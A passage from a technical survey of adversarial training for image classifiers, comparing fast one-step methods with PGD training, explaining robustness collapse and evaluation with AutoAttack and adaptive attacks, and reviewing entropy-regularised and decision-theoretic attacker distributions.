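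| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Time on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, with weight averaging | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% | 7,027 s |
| PGD, without weight averaging | 44.3% | 21.4% | 17.0% | 6,954 s |
| FGSM | 37.3% | 16.6% | 14.9% | 1,996 s |
| Random start | 43.1% | 21.4% | 16.3% | 1,902 s |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% | 24.9% | 18.8% | 1,941 s |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.9% | 26.3% | 19.6% | 2,647 s |
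| GradAlign | 48.0% | 25.4% | 17.9% | 5,612 s |
| ELLE | 32.5% | 21.2% | 18.8% | 2,943 s |
| NuAT | 50.1% | 14.4% | 10.2% | 2,937 s |
| LIET | 50.0% | 26.6% | 19.9% | 2,605 s |
| Pan's loss with resets | 50.5% | 27.2% | 20.5% | about 3,800 s |

Plain FGSM scores well above zero here because the benchmark averages the weights and keeps the checkpoint that did best under PGD on held-out images, which is usually one from before a collapse.

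Whether one-step training matches multi-step training depends on whether the multi-step baseline also uses weight averaging. All the one-step methods use it, and it alone raises PGD training from 44.3% to 50.5% on CIFAR-10. Most of the repairs score higher than PGD training without averaging, but the best of them roughly match PGD training with it. On CIFAR-10, Pan reports 50.45% against 50.49% for averaged PGD training, a difference far smaller than the variation between runs. On CIFAR-100, the result is 27.15% against 26.90%, with about half the computation. Pan selected the penalty weights separately for each dataset from trials scored with AutoAttack, so part of the 0.25-point lead on CIFAR-100 may come from picking the best-scoring setting.

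Some of the robustness also comes from giving up clean accuracy. Pan's four CIFAR-10 networks average 79.7% on unaltered images, compared with 82.4% for averaged PGD training. On CIFAR-100, LIET nearly equals PGD training under AutoAttack, but its clean accuracy is 50.5%, compared with 57.6% for PGD training. The comparison also depends on the test attack. On CIFAR-10, LIET beats averaged PGD training by almost two points under 50-step PGD but loses by half a point under AutoAttack.

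N-FGSM is a strong choice when training time matters, because it takes no longer than plain FGSM and comes within three points of averaged PGD training on all three datasets. Pan's method recovers the remaining points but takes nearly twice as long.

SORA isn't in the benchmark. Teymourian and colleagues compared it with other methods in their own set-up, where N-FGSM scores 44.0% on CIFAR-10 instead of 47.8%, so the two sets of figures can't be mixed. These are their AutoAttack results for an 18-layer residual network at 8/255:

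| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | PathMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 42.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| N-FGSM | 44.0% | 21.8% | 1.9% |
| GradAlign | 42.5% | 20.7% | 0.8% |
| ELLE | 40.6% | 19.7% | 34.6% |
| SORA | 43.8% | 21.6% | 35.5% |
| PGD, two steps | 42.3% | 20.7% | 40.8% |
| PGD, ten steps | 46.2% | 22.9% | 50.7% |

On the CIFAR datasets, SORA is about as robust as N-FGSM and has roughly one point more clean accuracy. Its advantage is on PathMNIST, where most other one-step methods fail. Two-step PGD beats SORA by five points there, but needs one extra forward and backward pass. It did not collapse in any of these comparisons.

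### Where the repairs fail

Several of these repairs fail at larger perturbation budgets. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that a random start raises the largest budget at which one-step training works on CIFAR-10 from 6/255 to 9/255, but accuracy under PGD is zero at 10/255. Even with early stopping, it reached only 22.2% at 16/255, compared with 30.7% for ten-step PGD training. Their proposed fix, GradAlign, stayed robust at these larger budgets.

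In experiments by Teymourian and colleagues, the robust accuracy of MultiGrad, which moves only those pixels whose gradient has the same sign from three random starts, fell from 36.7% at 12/255 to zero at 16/255. N-FGSM and SORA did not collapse at 16/255. N-FGSM had higher accuracy under ten-step PGD (29.2% against 27.1%), while SORA had higher clean accuracy (67.7% against 61.2%).

Changing the network can make a repair fail even when the dataset and budget stay the same. On CIFAR-10, the random start scored 42.5% under AutoAttack with one 18-layer network, averaged 14.2% with a slightly different 18-layer design because some runs collapsed, and scored zero with a wide network. SORA also has weaknesses, scoring 14.3% on Tiny-ImageNet with a wide network, where N-FGSM scored 16.6%.

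Long training reveals methods that fail in only some runs. In the benchmark, the AutoAttack accuracy of ELLE's three 100-epoch CIFAR-10 runs had a standard deviation of 25 points, which implies that at least one run lost nearly all its robustness. The runs still averaged 47.2% accuracy under 50-step PGD, so PGD did not detect most of the failure.

Pan saw no collapses in four runs with resets, but notes that this is statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as 53%. The resets also depend on detecting collapse from held-out images. In one collapsed run, accuracy was 59.2% on those images under ten-step PGD but fell to 25.6% on the test set under 50-step PGD. No reset based on the held-out images would have started in time.

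Teymourian and colleagues tested whether tuning could make one-step methods work on a new dataset, although they argue that a method needing several trial runs is no longer fast and that the time would be better used for PGD. On PathMNIST, GradAlign reached at most 8.7% accuracy under ten-step PGD across five penalty strengths. ELLE reached 44.2%, close to SORA, with a penalty 16 times its default strength, but the same penalty lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 45.1% to 40.7%.

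The SORA paper's argument against tuning is reasonable, but the choice of dataset favors SORA, because two of its constants were set on PathMNIST, where it most clearly beats its rivals. Raising the numerator in the step-size rule from 0.02 to 0.05 cut its accuracy there from 45.6% to 19.9%, so SORA also needs the right settings. The paper accepts that multi-step training may be the better choice when the amount of computation is not a major concern.

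### Fine-tuning and other cases where plain FGSM is enough

Sometimes there is nothing to repair. Mehouachi and Jabari compare one-step methods that fine-tune an ImageNet classifier for 15 epochs from weights learned in ordinary training. At a budget of 2/255, plain FGSM was the most robust of the four methods, with 38.2% accuracy under 50-step PGD. At 4/255 it reached 25.9%, against 28.4% for their adaptive $\ell_p$ step. Only at 6/255 did it collapse, while the $\ell_p$ step kept 19.8% and N-FGSM 17.1%. (The figures for the other methods come from the N-FGSM paper, so the training may have differed in detail.)

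The architecture also matters. A small vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, reached 21.9% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 after plain FGSM training and 22.2% after two-step PGD training. On PathMNIST, the same design collapsed to 8.0% with FGSM, compared with 43.1% with two-step PGD.

FGSM should work better for fine-tuning an already robust network than for training from ordinary weights. The loss of a robust network is usually close to linear within the perturbation budget, so a single step finds nearly the worst perturbation from the first batch. A short run with small updates may end before the loss becomes curved.

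A robust starting point doesn't protect a long run from collapse, though. When Pan applied the resets to plain FGSM training without limiting their number, training returned to its averaged weights 68 times in 100 epochs. Whether plain FGSM is safe for fine-tuning therefore probably depends as much on the budget, learning rate and number of epochs as on the initial weights. Running a multi-step attack on a few held-out batches after each epoch would catch most collapses with little extra compute.

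## What happens when the attacker adapts or breaks the assumed limits?

FGSM training, repaired or not, prepares a network for an attacker who raises the cross-entropy loss and changes each pixel value by at most $\varepsilon$. A real attacker only wants a wrong label and can use any method that produces one.

### A different loss and a better search

Cross-entropy can rise without changing the predicted label, as Cevher's example of the dog and the cat showed. It can also stop giving the attacker any direction at all. If $z_i$ is the network's score for label $i$ and $p_i$ is the probability it assigns, the input gradient is

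$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

Every coefficient shrinks to zero as $p_y$, the probability of the right label, approaches 1. Suppose the right label scores 10 and the two wrong ones score 7 and 2, so that $p_y$ is 95%. Multiplying all the scores by 100 changes no prediction, but it pushes the probabilities of the wrong labels below $10^{-130}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The computed gradient is then exactly zero, so neither FGSM nor PGD moves any pixel.

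Cevher's alternative, the margin loss $\max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y$, avoids this. It is positive exactly when the network is wrong, and its gradient doesn't vanish when the network is confident. Its size still depends on the scale of the scores, so Croce and Hein divide the scale out:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores, and DLR stands for "difference of logits ratio". For the scores above, the DLR loss is $-3/8$, with or without the factor of 100. On one CIFAR-10 network with 81.3% clean accuracy, an attack using cross-entropy reduced accuracy to 79.7%, and an attack using a version of the DLR loss reduced it to 41.2%.

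PGD can also miss the worst case. On the cubic loss where FGSM stepped in the wrong direction, gradient steps from a random start reached the worst case 37% of the time, so ten restarts would have a 99% chance of reaching it at least once. PGD also depends on its step size, which the user has to choose. Croce and Hein's variant, Auto-PGD, starts with steps of $2\varepsilon$ and checks its progress at set points. It halves the step if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, and then continues from the best point so far.

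In attacks on 43 networks, the choice of loss mattered more than the step-size rule. PGD with a well-chosen fixed step reduced average accuracy to 54.8% with cross-entropy and 50.5% with the DLR loss, while Auto-PGD reduced it to 54.0% and 48.5%, respectively.

### The four parts of AutoAttack

AutoAttack combines two versions of Auto-PGD with two attacks that work differently:

| Attack | How it searches | False robustness it is meant to catch |
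|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD on cross-entropy | 100 gradient steps that shorten when progress stalls | A badly chosen step size |
| Auto-PGD on the DLR loss | The same, aimed in turn at the nine highest-scoring wrong labels | Cross-entropy gradients that vanish |
| FAB | Looks for the smallest perturbation that gives each of those nine labels, using gradients of the scores | Some masked gradients on which loss-raising attacks stall |
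| Square Attack | 5,000 queries and no gradients | Masked gradients in general |

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Using several attacks helps because each one sometimes fails badly. One defence, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest values in each layer, so a tiny change in the input can change which units are active. Its designers reported 52.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10. FAB didn't make the network misclassify any additional images, but accuracy fell to 40.0% and 32.3% under the two versions of Auto-PGD, 20.4% under Square Attack, and 18.5% under all four attacks combined.

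The CIFAR-10 network that Wong and colleagues trained with a random start lost little accuracy, falling from a reported 46.1% to 43.2%. The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues dropped by about the same amount, from 47.0% to 44.0%. Successful one-step training can therefore produce robustness that isn't an artefact of the test.

Testing with PGD does seem to overstate the robustness of one-step methods more than that of PGD training, though. In Pan and Yao's benchmark on CIFAR-10, replacing 50-step PGD with AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of every fast method by at least 4.4 points. PGD training lost 2.0 points, or 3.7 with weight averaging. The method of Kim and colleagues, which trains on the shortest step that fools the network, fell from 51.5% to 38.3%, perhaps because such examples lie only just past the decision boundary. On CIFAR-100 the difference mostly disappeared. PGD training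 lost 4.4 points without weight averaging and 5.0 with it, while the fast methods lost between 4.2 and 7.2.

### Attackers who can only send queries

An attacker without access to the parameters can't compute gradients directly. A score-based attacker sees the probability of each label, and a decision-based attacker sees only the chosen label. Either can also use a transfer attack from a substitute network.

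*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) showed how little a score-based attacker needs. The attack first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, randomly shifting each stripe's colour values up or down by $\varepsilon$. Then, at each step, it picks a random square and sets the perturbation in each colour channel there to $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$. It keeps the change if the correct label's lead over the strongest wrong label shrinks, and otherwise discards it. The squares get smaller on a fixed schedule. On a 32-by-32 image, squares that start at 5% of the area shrink from seven pixels wide to one.

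Apart from clipping, every perturbation Square Attack tries is a corner of the allowed box, like FGSM's. Square Attack measures the effect of each corner it tries, whereas FGSM infers the best corner from the gradient at the centre. Curvature in the loss close to the image can therefore mislead FGSM but has no effect on Square Attack, which doesn't use that gradient.

As with transfer attacks, if an attack that only queries the network does more damage than attacks that use its gradients, those gradients are masked. On MNIST, Auto-PGD left the random-start network of Wong and colleagues with at least 86.3% accuracy, while the query-only Square Attack left it with 83.1%. For the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues, the figures were 90.6% and 88.6%, so mild masking on MNIST is not limited to one-step training. On CIFAR-10, Square Attack left the same groups' networks with about ten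 points more accuracy than the gradient attacks did, as expected when gradients are not masked.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list five signs of masked gradients: black-box attacks beat white-box ones, one-step attacks beat multi-step ones, random sampling finds adversarial examples when gradient-based attacks don't, a larger perturbation limit doesn't help the attacker, and removing the limit doesn't bring accuracy to zero. Researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof of robustness, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that some masked networks show none of them.

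A network that has collapsed under FGSM training easily passes the check that multi-step attacks should beat one-step attacks, even though its gradient at the clean image is misleading. If the attack is FGSM, the network fails the check that a larger budget should make the attack succeed more often, because shorter steps often fool it when longer ones don't.

### Larger budgets

A larger budget reduces a linear classifier's margin more. The classifier in the logistic regression example had a margin of 0.6 and $\|w\|_1 = 3.5$, so it withstands any budget below $0.6/3.5$, or about 0.17, and fails above it. No training budget guarantees that a classifier will withstand attacks up to this threshold on every image, and a cautious defender might train at a larger $\varepsilon$ than they expect to face.

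This precaution works less well for FGSM. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) reports that a larger training budget improves multi-step training to some extent but doesn't help FGSM, with or without a random start, because both versions collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that a shorter step avoids the collapse and keeps plain FGSM training robust at much higher budgets. But the shorter step confines training to a smaller box than an attacker with a larger budget can use, so they looked for another remedy.

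Tests at very large perturbation budgets are hard to interpret. *ZeroGrad* (2021) cautions that at 16/255 on CIFAR-10, an attacker may change what some images show. A wrong answer on such an image isn't necessarily a failure of the network.

### Other norms and rotations

The $\ell_\infty$ budget also fixes the shape of the allowed region. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$ on MNIST, an attacker can change all 784 pixels but can't turn any from black to white. A Euclidean budget of 2 lets the attacker do that to four pixels. An $\ell_1$ budget limits the sum of the absolute changes, so a budget of 10 lets the attacker do it to ten.

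Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that resisting one kind of change can require features that are fragile under another. Their artificial task has one strong feature, equal to the label ($+1$ or $-1$) most of the time, and many weak features, each slightly correlated with the label. With 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.02 times the label and a standard deviation of 1, the sum has a mean of $\pm 200$ and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label 97.7% of the time.

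An $\ell_\infty$ attacker who shifts every feature by 0.04 reverses the sign of the weak features' mean, but hardly affects the strong feature. An $\ell_1$ attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the strong feature, but can move the sum of the weak ones by only 2. Tramèr and Boneh showed that, for attacks of these sizes, no classifier can average more than 50% accuracy over the two attacks, which is chance.

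The trade-off is less absolute on real images. A CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255 kept 71.0% accuracy under that attack. Its accuracy fell to 16.4% when the attacker could choose between $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ perturbations for each image, and to 8.7% when the alternative to $\ell_\infty$ was a rotation of up to 30 degrees combined with a shift of up to three pixels.

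Training on whichever of the two attacks increased the loss more raised these figures to 61.1% and 65.7%. An attacker who combined a smaller rotation with a smaller $\ell_\infty$ perturbation reduced the 65.7% to 56.0%. The stronger perturbations lay outside the region searched during training, a limitation that FGSM training shares. A poor inner search can't explain these failures, because the training attack was PGD.

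PGD training can also mask gradients, at least on MNIST. Tramèr and Boneh's $\ell_\infty$-trained network learned to compare pixels with a threshold, as Mądry and colleagues' network had. An $\ell_2$ attacker can push a black pixel past the threshold, but the derivative is zero below it, so gradient attacks don't find this change. Decision-based attacks, which don't use gradients, exposed the weakness. Training against gradient attacks in the $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms together didn't solve the problem, and the resulting network kept only about 50% accuracy once the tests included gradient-free attacks.

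In *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2019) got around the flat region by averaging gradients at randomly perturbed copies of the image. Their attack reduced a PGD-trained MNIST network's accuracy to 0.0%, compared with 92.8% under ordinary $\ell_2$ PGD. The $\ell_2$ budget of 4 was large, but a budget of 2 still reduced accuracy to 41.0%. They saw nothing similar on CIFAR-10. FGSM training, by contrast, often masks gradients for the same norm and budget it trains on, including on CIFAR-10.

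### Attacks designed for the defence

A fixed set of attacks can miss a weakness that someone who had read the defence's code would find. Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one built after the defender has settled every detail of the defence. The attacker uses those details and is limited only by the threat model.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that their design made gradients useless, whereas an FGSM-trained network learns to mask them. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. The claims of the remaining two defences held. PGD training kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. The cascade method of Na and colleagues, which trains on one-step attacks and on multi-step examples from an earlier network, kept only 15%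 at about half that budget.

Two of the broken defences bear directly on one-step methods. One randomly switched off units in the network, and its designers had tested it with a single gradient step. A longer attack that averaged ten gradients at each step reduced its accuracy to 0%. The other encoded each pixel as a row of zeros and ones and added adversarial training, which gave 80% accuracy under its designers' attack. A stronger attack that computed gradients through a smooth approximation of the encoding reduced this to 30%. That was lower than the accuracy of PGD training without the encoding, because the network had trained on an attack that was too weak.

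By 2020, nearly all new defences came with an adaptive evaluation. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) chose thirteen of them from leading conferences and circumvented them all with known techniques. Many of the original evaluations had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. No single strategy worked against all thirteen, and the paper concludes that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

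A good score on AutoAttack doesn't prove that a model is robust, because the attack is automated. Croce and Hein, who created it, call it a minimal test. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, therefore lists the AutoAttack result beside the lowest accuracy under any known attack. For k-Winners-Take-All, more restarts of Square Attack lowered accuracy from 18.5% to 7.4%.

Adapting the attack matters even at the top of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table. The leading network has 73.7% accuracy at 8/255. MeanSparse, a method that simplifies the internal features of a trained network, appears to raise this to 75.3%, but an attack adapted to MeanSparse lowers it to 73.1%, slightly below the original network's accuracy. The same happens on the CIFAR-100 table, where MeanSparse seems to improve a network from 42.7% to 44.8% until an adapted attack brings it down to 42.3%. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports 62.1%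 robust accuracy on ImageNet for a MeanSparse network, and these reversals are a reason to treat that figure cautiously.

Two papers from 2026 describe further gaps in robustness evaluation. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* examines defences that add extra "dummy" labels to the network's outputs. AutoAttack stops when the correct label no longer has the highest score. These defences make a dummy label the easiest one to raise, and the defender isn't harmed when the network chooses it, so AutoAttack greatly overstates their robustness. *Auto-ART* highlights an earlier finding that TRADES, a well-established form of multi-step adversarial training, can mask gradients under some training settings.

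Researchers also shorten AutoAttack to save time. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB, reduces the attack from 100 steps to 40 and uses a quarter of the test images. That is enough to compare networks tested in the same way, but with 2,500 images, sampling error alone is about two percentage points either way at 50% accuracy, larger than many of the differences between one-step methods.

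On RobustBench, the one-step networks by Andriushchenko and Flammarion (43.9%) and by Wong and colleagues (43.2%) score close to the much larger original PGD-trained network by Mądry and colleagues (44.0%). All three are about 30 points behind the leader. The training attack can explain little of that gap, because the leader is far larger and trained on 300 million additional synthetic images.

### Is the worst-case attacker realistic?

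Many deployed systems will never face an attacker with full knowledge. Someone trying to get a phishing page past a filter usually can't download the filter's parameters, and the filter's operator can block accounts that send thousands of nearly identical images. For such an operator, a white-box accuracy of zero poorly predicts actual losses, and raising it may not be worth losing several points of clean accuracy. Gallego and colleagues object to the assumption of full knowledge for similar reasons.

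Athalye and colleagues accept that a defender may keep some things secret, but they would always grant the attacker the architecture, the training algorithm and the ability to send queries. They also reject artificial limits on computing power, since slowing an attack from one second to ten doesn't make a defence more robust. Experience supports them, as Kurakin and colleagues expected outsiders to be limited to one-step attacks, but better transfer attacks and Square Attack showed that they weren't. The defences broken in 2018 and 2020 had looked safe only because their designers had tested them with weaker attacks.

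This reply is convincing as a standard for claims of robustness, but an operator can't use it to predict how often attacks will happen or how strong they will be. The white-box attacker also isn't the worst case in every respect, since an attacker needs only queries to try every small rotation and shift. Based on the averages that Tramèr and Boneh report, this alone reduced the accuracy of their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network to about 9%. A defender who expects poorly informed attackers has good reason to assume less than white-box knowledge, but should also allow for changes that don't fit an $\ell_\infty$ budget.

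### Tests for a claim about one-step training

A 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises, asks for adaptive attacks, a varied set of attacks and evidence that they have converged. For one-step training, that suggests the following tests:

- Run PGD with at least 50 steps and several restarts, then all four parts of AutoAttack on the full test set.
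- Report Square Attack separately. If it does more damage than the gradient attacks, the gradients are masked.
- Measure accuracy at budgets both below and above the training budget. It should fall steadily, and reach zero when the budget is unlimited.
- Train with several random seeds, and test the final network as well as the best checkpoint. When Mehouachi and Jabari put the plain FGSM step into their own training recipe as a control, one of three seeds collapsed.
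- Test other norms and small rotations, or limit the claim to $\ell_\infty$ perturbations.
- Design an attack around the particular repair, and run it on a PGD-trained network with the same architecture, data and weight averaging.

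## Does a spread-out attacker distribution do better than a single attack?

For a known classifier, loss and budget, no attacker distribution has a higher expected loss than a point mass on the worst perturbation. But a defender seldom knows that much about the attacker. Gallego and colleagues argue that a defender who is unsure of the attacker's method, budget, number of steps and knowledge of the classifier should train on attacks that vary in the same ways. Varied attacks might also help regardless of what real attackers do, because the attack used in training usually misses the worst perturbation, and several attempts in different places may make up for one that fails.

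### Simulating the attacker's decision

Gallego and colleagues build on adversarial risk analysis, which treats the attacker as a decision-maker whose goals and beliefs the defender can only guess. Suppose the attacker gains when the classifier accepts a bad item, such as a piece of malware, as a good one. An attacker who holds such an item submits the version

$$x' = \arg\max_{z}\; \sum_{c\,\in\,\text{good classes}} u_c\; p_c(z)$$

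where $u_c$ is the attacker's gain if the classifier assigns the item to good class $c$, and $p_c(z)$ is the probability the attacker gives to that outcome after submitting $z$. Game theorists usually assume that the defender knows both quantities. In adversarial risk analysis the defender puts a probability distribution on each, draws a value from each, and solves the attacker's problem for that draw. Repeating this many times gives a sample from $p(x'|x)$.

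For example, the attacker may believe that a file will pass with probability 0.60 after hiding one feature and 0.57 after hiding another, and so hide the first. A defender who is unsure of these beliefs might draw 0.58 and 0.61 instead and predict that the attacker will hide the second. Each draw leads to one optimal attack, so the resulting distribution is a mixture of point masses. It is spread out because the defender is uncertain about the attacker's beliefs, not because any attacker in the model chooses at random.

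### The malware test

The main experiment uses this distribution when the classifier is running, not during training. Given a file $x'$ that someone may have altered, the method draws files from the original data, simulates an attack on each, and keeps those whose attacked versions resemble $x'$. It then averages the classifier's predictions over the files it kept, since any of them might be the original.

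The data describe each file by 76 yes-or-no features, and half of the files are malware. A linear classifier sorts them into trojans, adware, viruses and harmless programs. Its accuracy was 0.68 on unaltered files and 0.52 when the attacker could change one feature of each malware file. With the simulated attacker, accuracy under attack rose to 0.66.

Gallego and colleagues also tried a cruder defence that treats all 76 files one change away from $x'$ as equally likely originals. Its accuracy was 0.52, no better than having no defence. Its distribution is more spread out than the simulated attacker's, but at most one of the 76 files is the true original, so the right one gets a weight of about 1%. Simulating the attacker works better because it concentrates the weight on alterations that would benefit an attacker.

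The test favoured the defender in one respect, because the defender's distributions were centred on the attacker's real gains and probabilities and had little variance. Moving those centres away from the real values would test the method in the conditions it is meant for, where the defender knows little about the attacker.

### Sampling attacks on images

Searching for possible originals takes too long with images, so Gallego and colleagues move the work into training, where the defender only has to simulate attacks on known images. They replace the usual search for the worst perturbation with Langevin dynamics, which is gradient ascent with noise added at every step:

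$$x_{t+1} = x_t + a\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y) + \sqrt{2a}\;z_t, \qquad z_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

With small steps $a$ and a long run, the points the attack visits have a density proportional to $e^{L}$. For cross-entropy, $e^{L}$ is one divided by the probability the classifier gives the right label, so an input where that probability is 10% is nine times as likely as one where it is 90%.

The defender also randomizes the number of steps and the step size for each attack, and can choose at random between attack methods. To represent an attacker who doesn't know the model's exact parameters, the simulated attack uses parameters drawn from a Bayesian posterior, a distribution over the values that fit the training data.

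The paper contains two versions of the Langevin step. The formula in its text uses the sign of the gradient, as FGSM does, while its algorithm uses the gradient itself. Only the algorithm's version samples from a density proportional to $e^L$. Suppose the loss rises by 3 as one pixel increases by 0.1. Using the gradient makes the top of the slope about 20 times ($e^3$) as likely as the bottom. Using the sign replaces any upward slope with a slope of 1, so the top is only about 1.1 times ($e^{0.1}$) as likely. With many pixels, the signs are generally not the gradient of any function, and the sampled distribution has no simple formula.

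The sign version also adds too much noise. At $a = 0.01$, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, each step moves a pixel by 0.01 towards higher loss and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.14. Over ten steps, the attack moves the pixel by at most 0.10, while the noise reaches a standard deviation of about 0.45. Unless the implementation reduces the noise, the network trains mostly on random noise, which Goodfellow and colleagues found to give little protection. As printed, neither version keeps the image within a perturbation budget. Some limit is necessary because $e^L$ is never below 1, so its integral over an unbounded space is infinite.

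### The training objective and the MNIST test

Training maximises

$$\log p(y|x) + \log p(y|x') - |f(x) - f(x')| - |\log p(x) - \log p(x')|$$

where $f$ is the network's list of class scores and $x'$ is a sampled attack. The log-probabilities of the label reward correct answers on both versions of the image, and $|f(x)-f(x')|$ penalises scores that change under attack. The remaining penalty treats the classifier as a model of the images themselves, with $p(x)$ proportional to $\sum_i e^{f_i(x)}$. The unknown constant of proportionality cancels in the difference. If training makes $x$ and $x'$ equally plausible, the defender no longer needs to guess the original before classifying. (The paper states this as an objective to maximise, but its training algorithm moves against the gradient, so one of the signs must be wrong.)

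Gallego and colleagues used their method to train a network with one hidden layer of 50 units on MNIST for five epochs. Under FGSM and PGD attacks at a range of budgets, it remained more accurate than a network trained with standard adversarial training. The average difference in $\log p$ between clean and PGD-attacked images was 2.20 for the undefended network, 1.76 after standard adversarial training, and 0.07 with their method.

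This comparison changes the attacker distribution and the loss at the same time, so we can't tell from it which one helped. The 0.07 is to be expected, because the objective penalises that difference directly. Adding both penalties to ordinary adversarial training would separate the two effects. The network is also very small, and the tests include neither AutoAttack nor an attack adapted to the randomised training. The paper was still under submission when Gallego Alcalá completed the thesis in June 2021.

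### Rewarding the attacker for spread

Dong and colleagues start from the worst case instead of from the defender's ignorance. With their entropy term $H(p) = -\mathbb{E}_p[\log p(\delta)]$, which rewards spread, the attacker's problem for a fixed network and image becomes

$$\max_p\; \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p}[L(\delta)] + \lambda H(p)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the value of spread. This problem has an exact solution. Let

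$$q(\delta) = \frac{e^{L(\delta)/\lambda}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \int e^{L(\delta)/\lambda}\,d\delta$$

with the integral taken over the allowed perturbations. Taking logarithms gives $L = \lambda\log q + \lambda\log Z$, and substituting this into the attacker's objective gives

$$\lambda\log Z \;-\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p}\left[\log\frac{p(\delta)}{q(\delta)}\right]$$

The expectation is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between $p$ and $q$, which is never negative and is zero only when $p = q$. The best distribution is therefore $q$, which gives each perturbation a probability proportional to $e^{L/\lambda}$.

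Suppose only three perturbations are possible, with losses of 0.2, 1.0 and 1.8:

| $\lambda$ | Weight on 0.2 | Weight on 1.0 | Weight on 1.8 | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 1.62 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 1.08 |

The attacker becomes a point mass on the worst perturbation as $\lambda$ shrinks to zero, and uniform noise as $\lambda$ grows. The Langevin sampler that Gallego and colleagues describe corresponds to $\lambda = 1$. On the cubic loss where FGSM reached a loss of only 0.2, the spread-out attacker has an expected loss of about 1.16 at $\lambda = 0.5$ and 1.75 at $\lambda = 0.05$, close to the worst case of 1.8.

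Entropy also helps when several perturbations tie for the highest loss. In Cevher's counterexample, where the loss is $\theta\delta$, training on a single tied perturbation moves $\theta$ away from its best value of 0. The entropy-regularised attacker is uniform at $\theta = 0$, so the average gradient is zero and $\theta$ stays there. In general, $\lambda\log Z$ is a smoothed version of the worst-case loss, without the kinks that ties produce.

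The right value of $\lambda$ depends on the number of pixels. If the loss is linear, the best distribution treats each pixel separately, with a density proportional to $e^{g_i\delta_i/\lambda}$. If a full FGSM step raises the loss by 2 and 3,072 pixel values contribute equally, each contributes about 0.00065. A $\lambda$ much larger than that makes the distribution nearly uniform. Dong and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.01, about 15 times larger, yet attacks drawn from their learned distributions were as strong as PGD. This suggests that their code averages the entropy over pixels instead of summing it.

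### What spreading adds on CIFAR-10

Nobody can sample exactly from $q$ for a large network, so Dong and colleagues use simpler distributions. In the basic version, each pixel's perturbation is $\varepsilon\tanh(u)$, where $u$ follows a normal distribution and $\tanh$ keeps the perturbation within the budget. For every image, seven steps of gradient ascent adjust the means and standard deviations, and each step averages the gradient over five sampled perturbations. Training takes nearly five times as long as PGD training.

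Two faster versions train a second network, a generator, to produce the attacks. In one, the generator outputs the means and standard deviations. In the other, it receives random numbers along with the image and outputs a perturbation directly, so the distribution needs no explicit formula. Both take about half as long as PGD training.

The table shows accuracy for a wide residual network at a perturbation budget of 8/255. The last column counts an image as correct only if the network withstands all six test attacks, which include 100-step PGD and an attack on the network's internal features.

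| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | All six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.81% | 12.05% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| FGSM | 93.80% | 79.86% | 0.12% | 0.01% |
| PGD | 86.91% | 58.30% | 50.03% | 48.26% |
| Learned distribution, basic | 86.89% | 60.41% | 52.18% | 50.56% |
| Learned distribution, generator gives means and deviations | 87.82% | 62.42% | 51.95% | 50.04% |
| Learned distribution, generator gives perturbation | 88.00% | 64.89% | 52.28% | 49.81% |

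Replacing FGSM with PGD raises accuracy by 48 points, and replacing PGD with a learned distribution raises it by another 2.3. On these figures, training on a more harmful attack improves accuracy far more than spreading the attack out.

The 48-point gap overstates how much a better-placed attack generally helps. The FGSM baseline uses an attack aimed at a chosen wrong label, and its results look like those of a network whose robustness has collapsed. Wong and colleagues showed that one-step training does far better when it avoids this collapse. The gap therefore measures how much robustness is lost when the training attack stops working.

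The 2.3-point difference probably understates the effect of spreading, because random starts already spread out the PGD baseline's attacks. On an undefended network, PGD attacks on the same image were on average 1.56 apart in Euclidean distance, compared with 1.95 for samples from the learned distribution.

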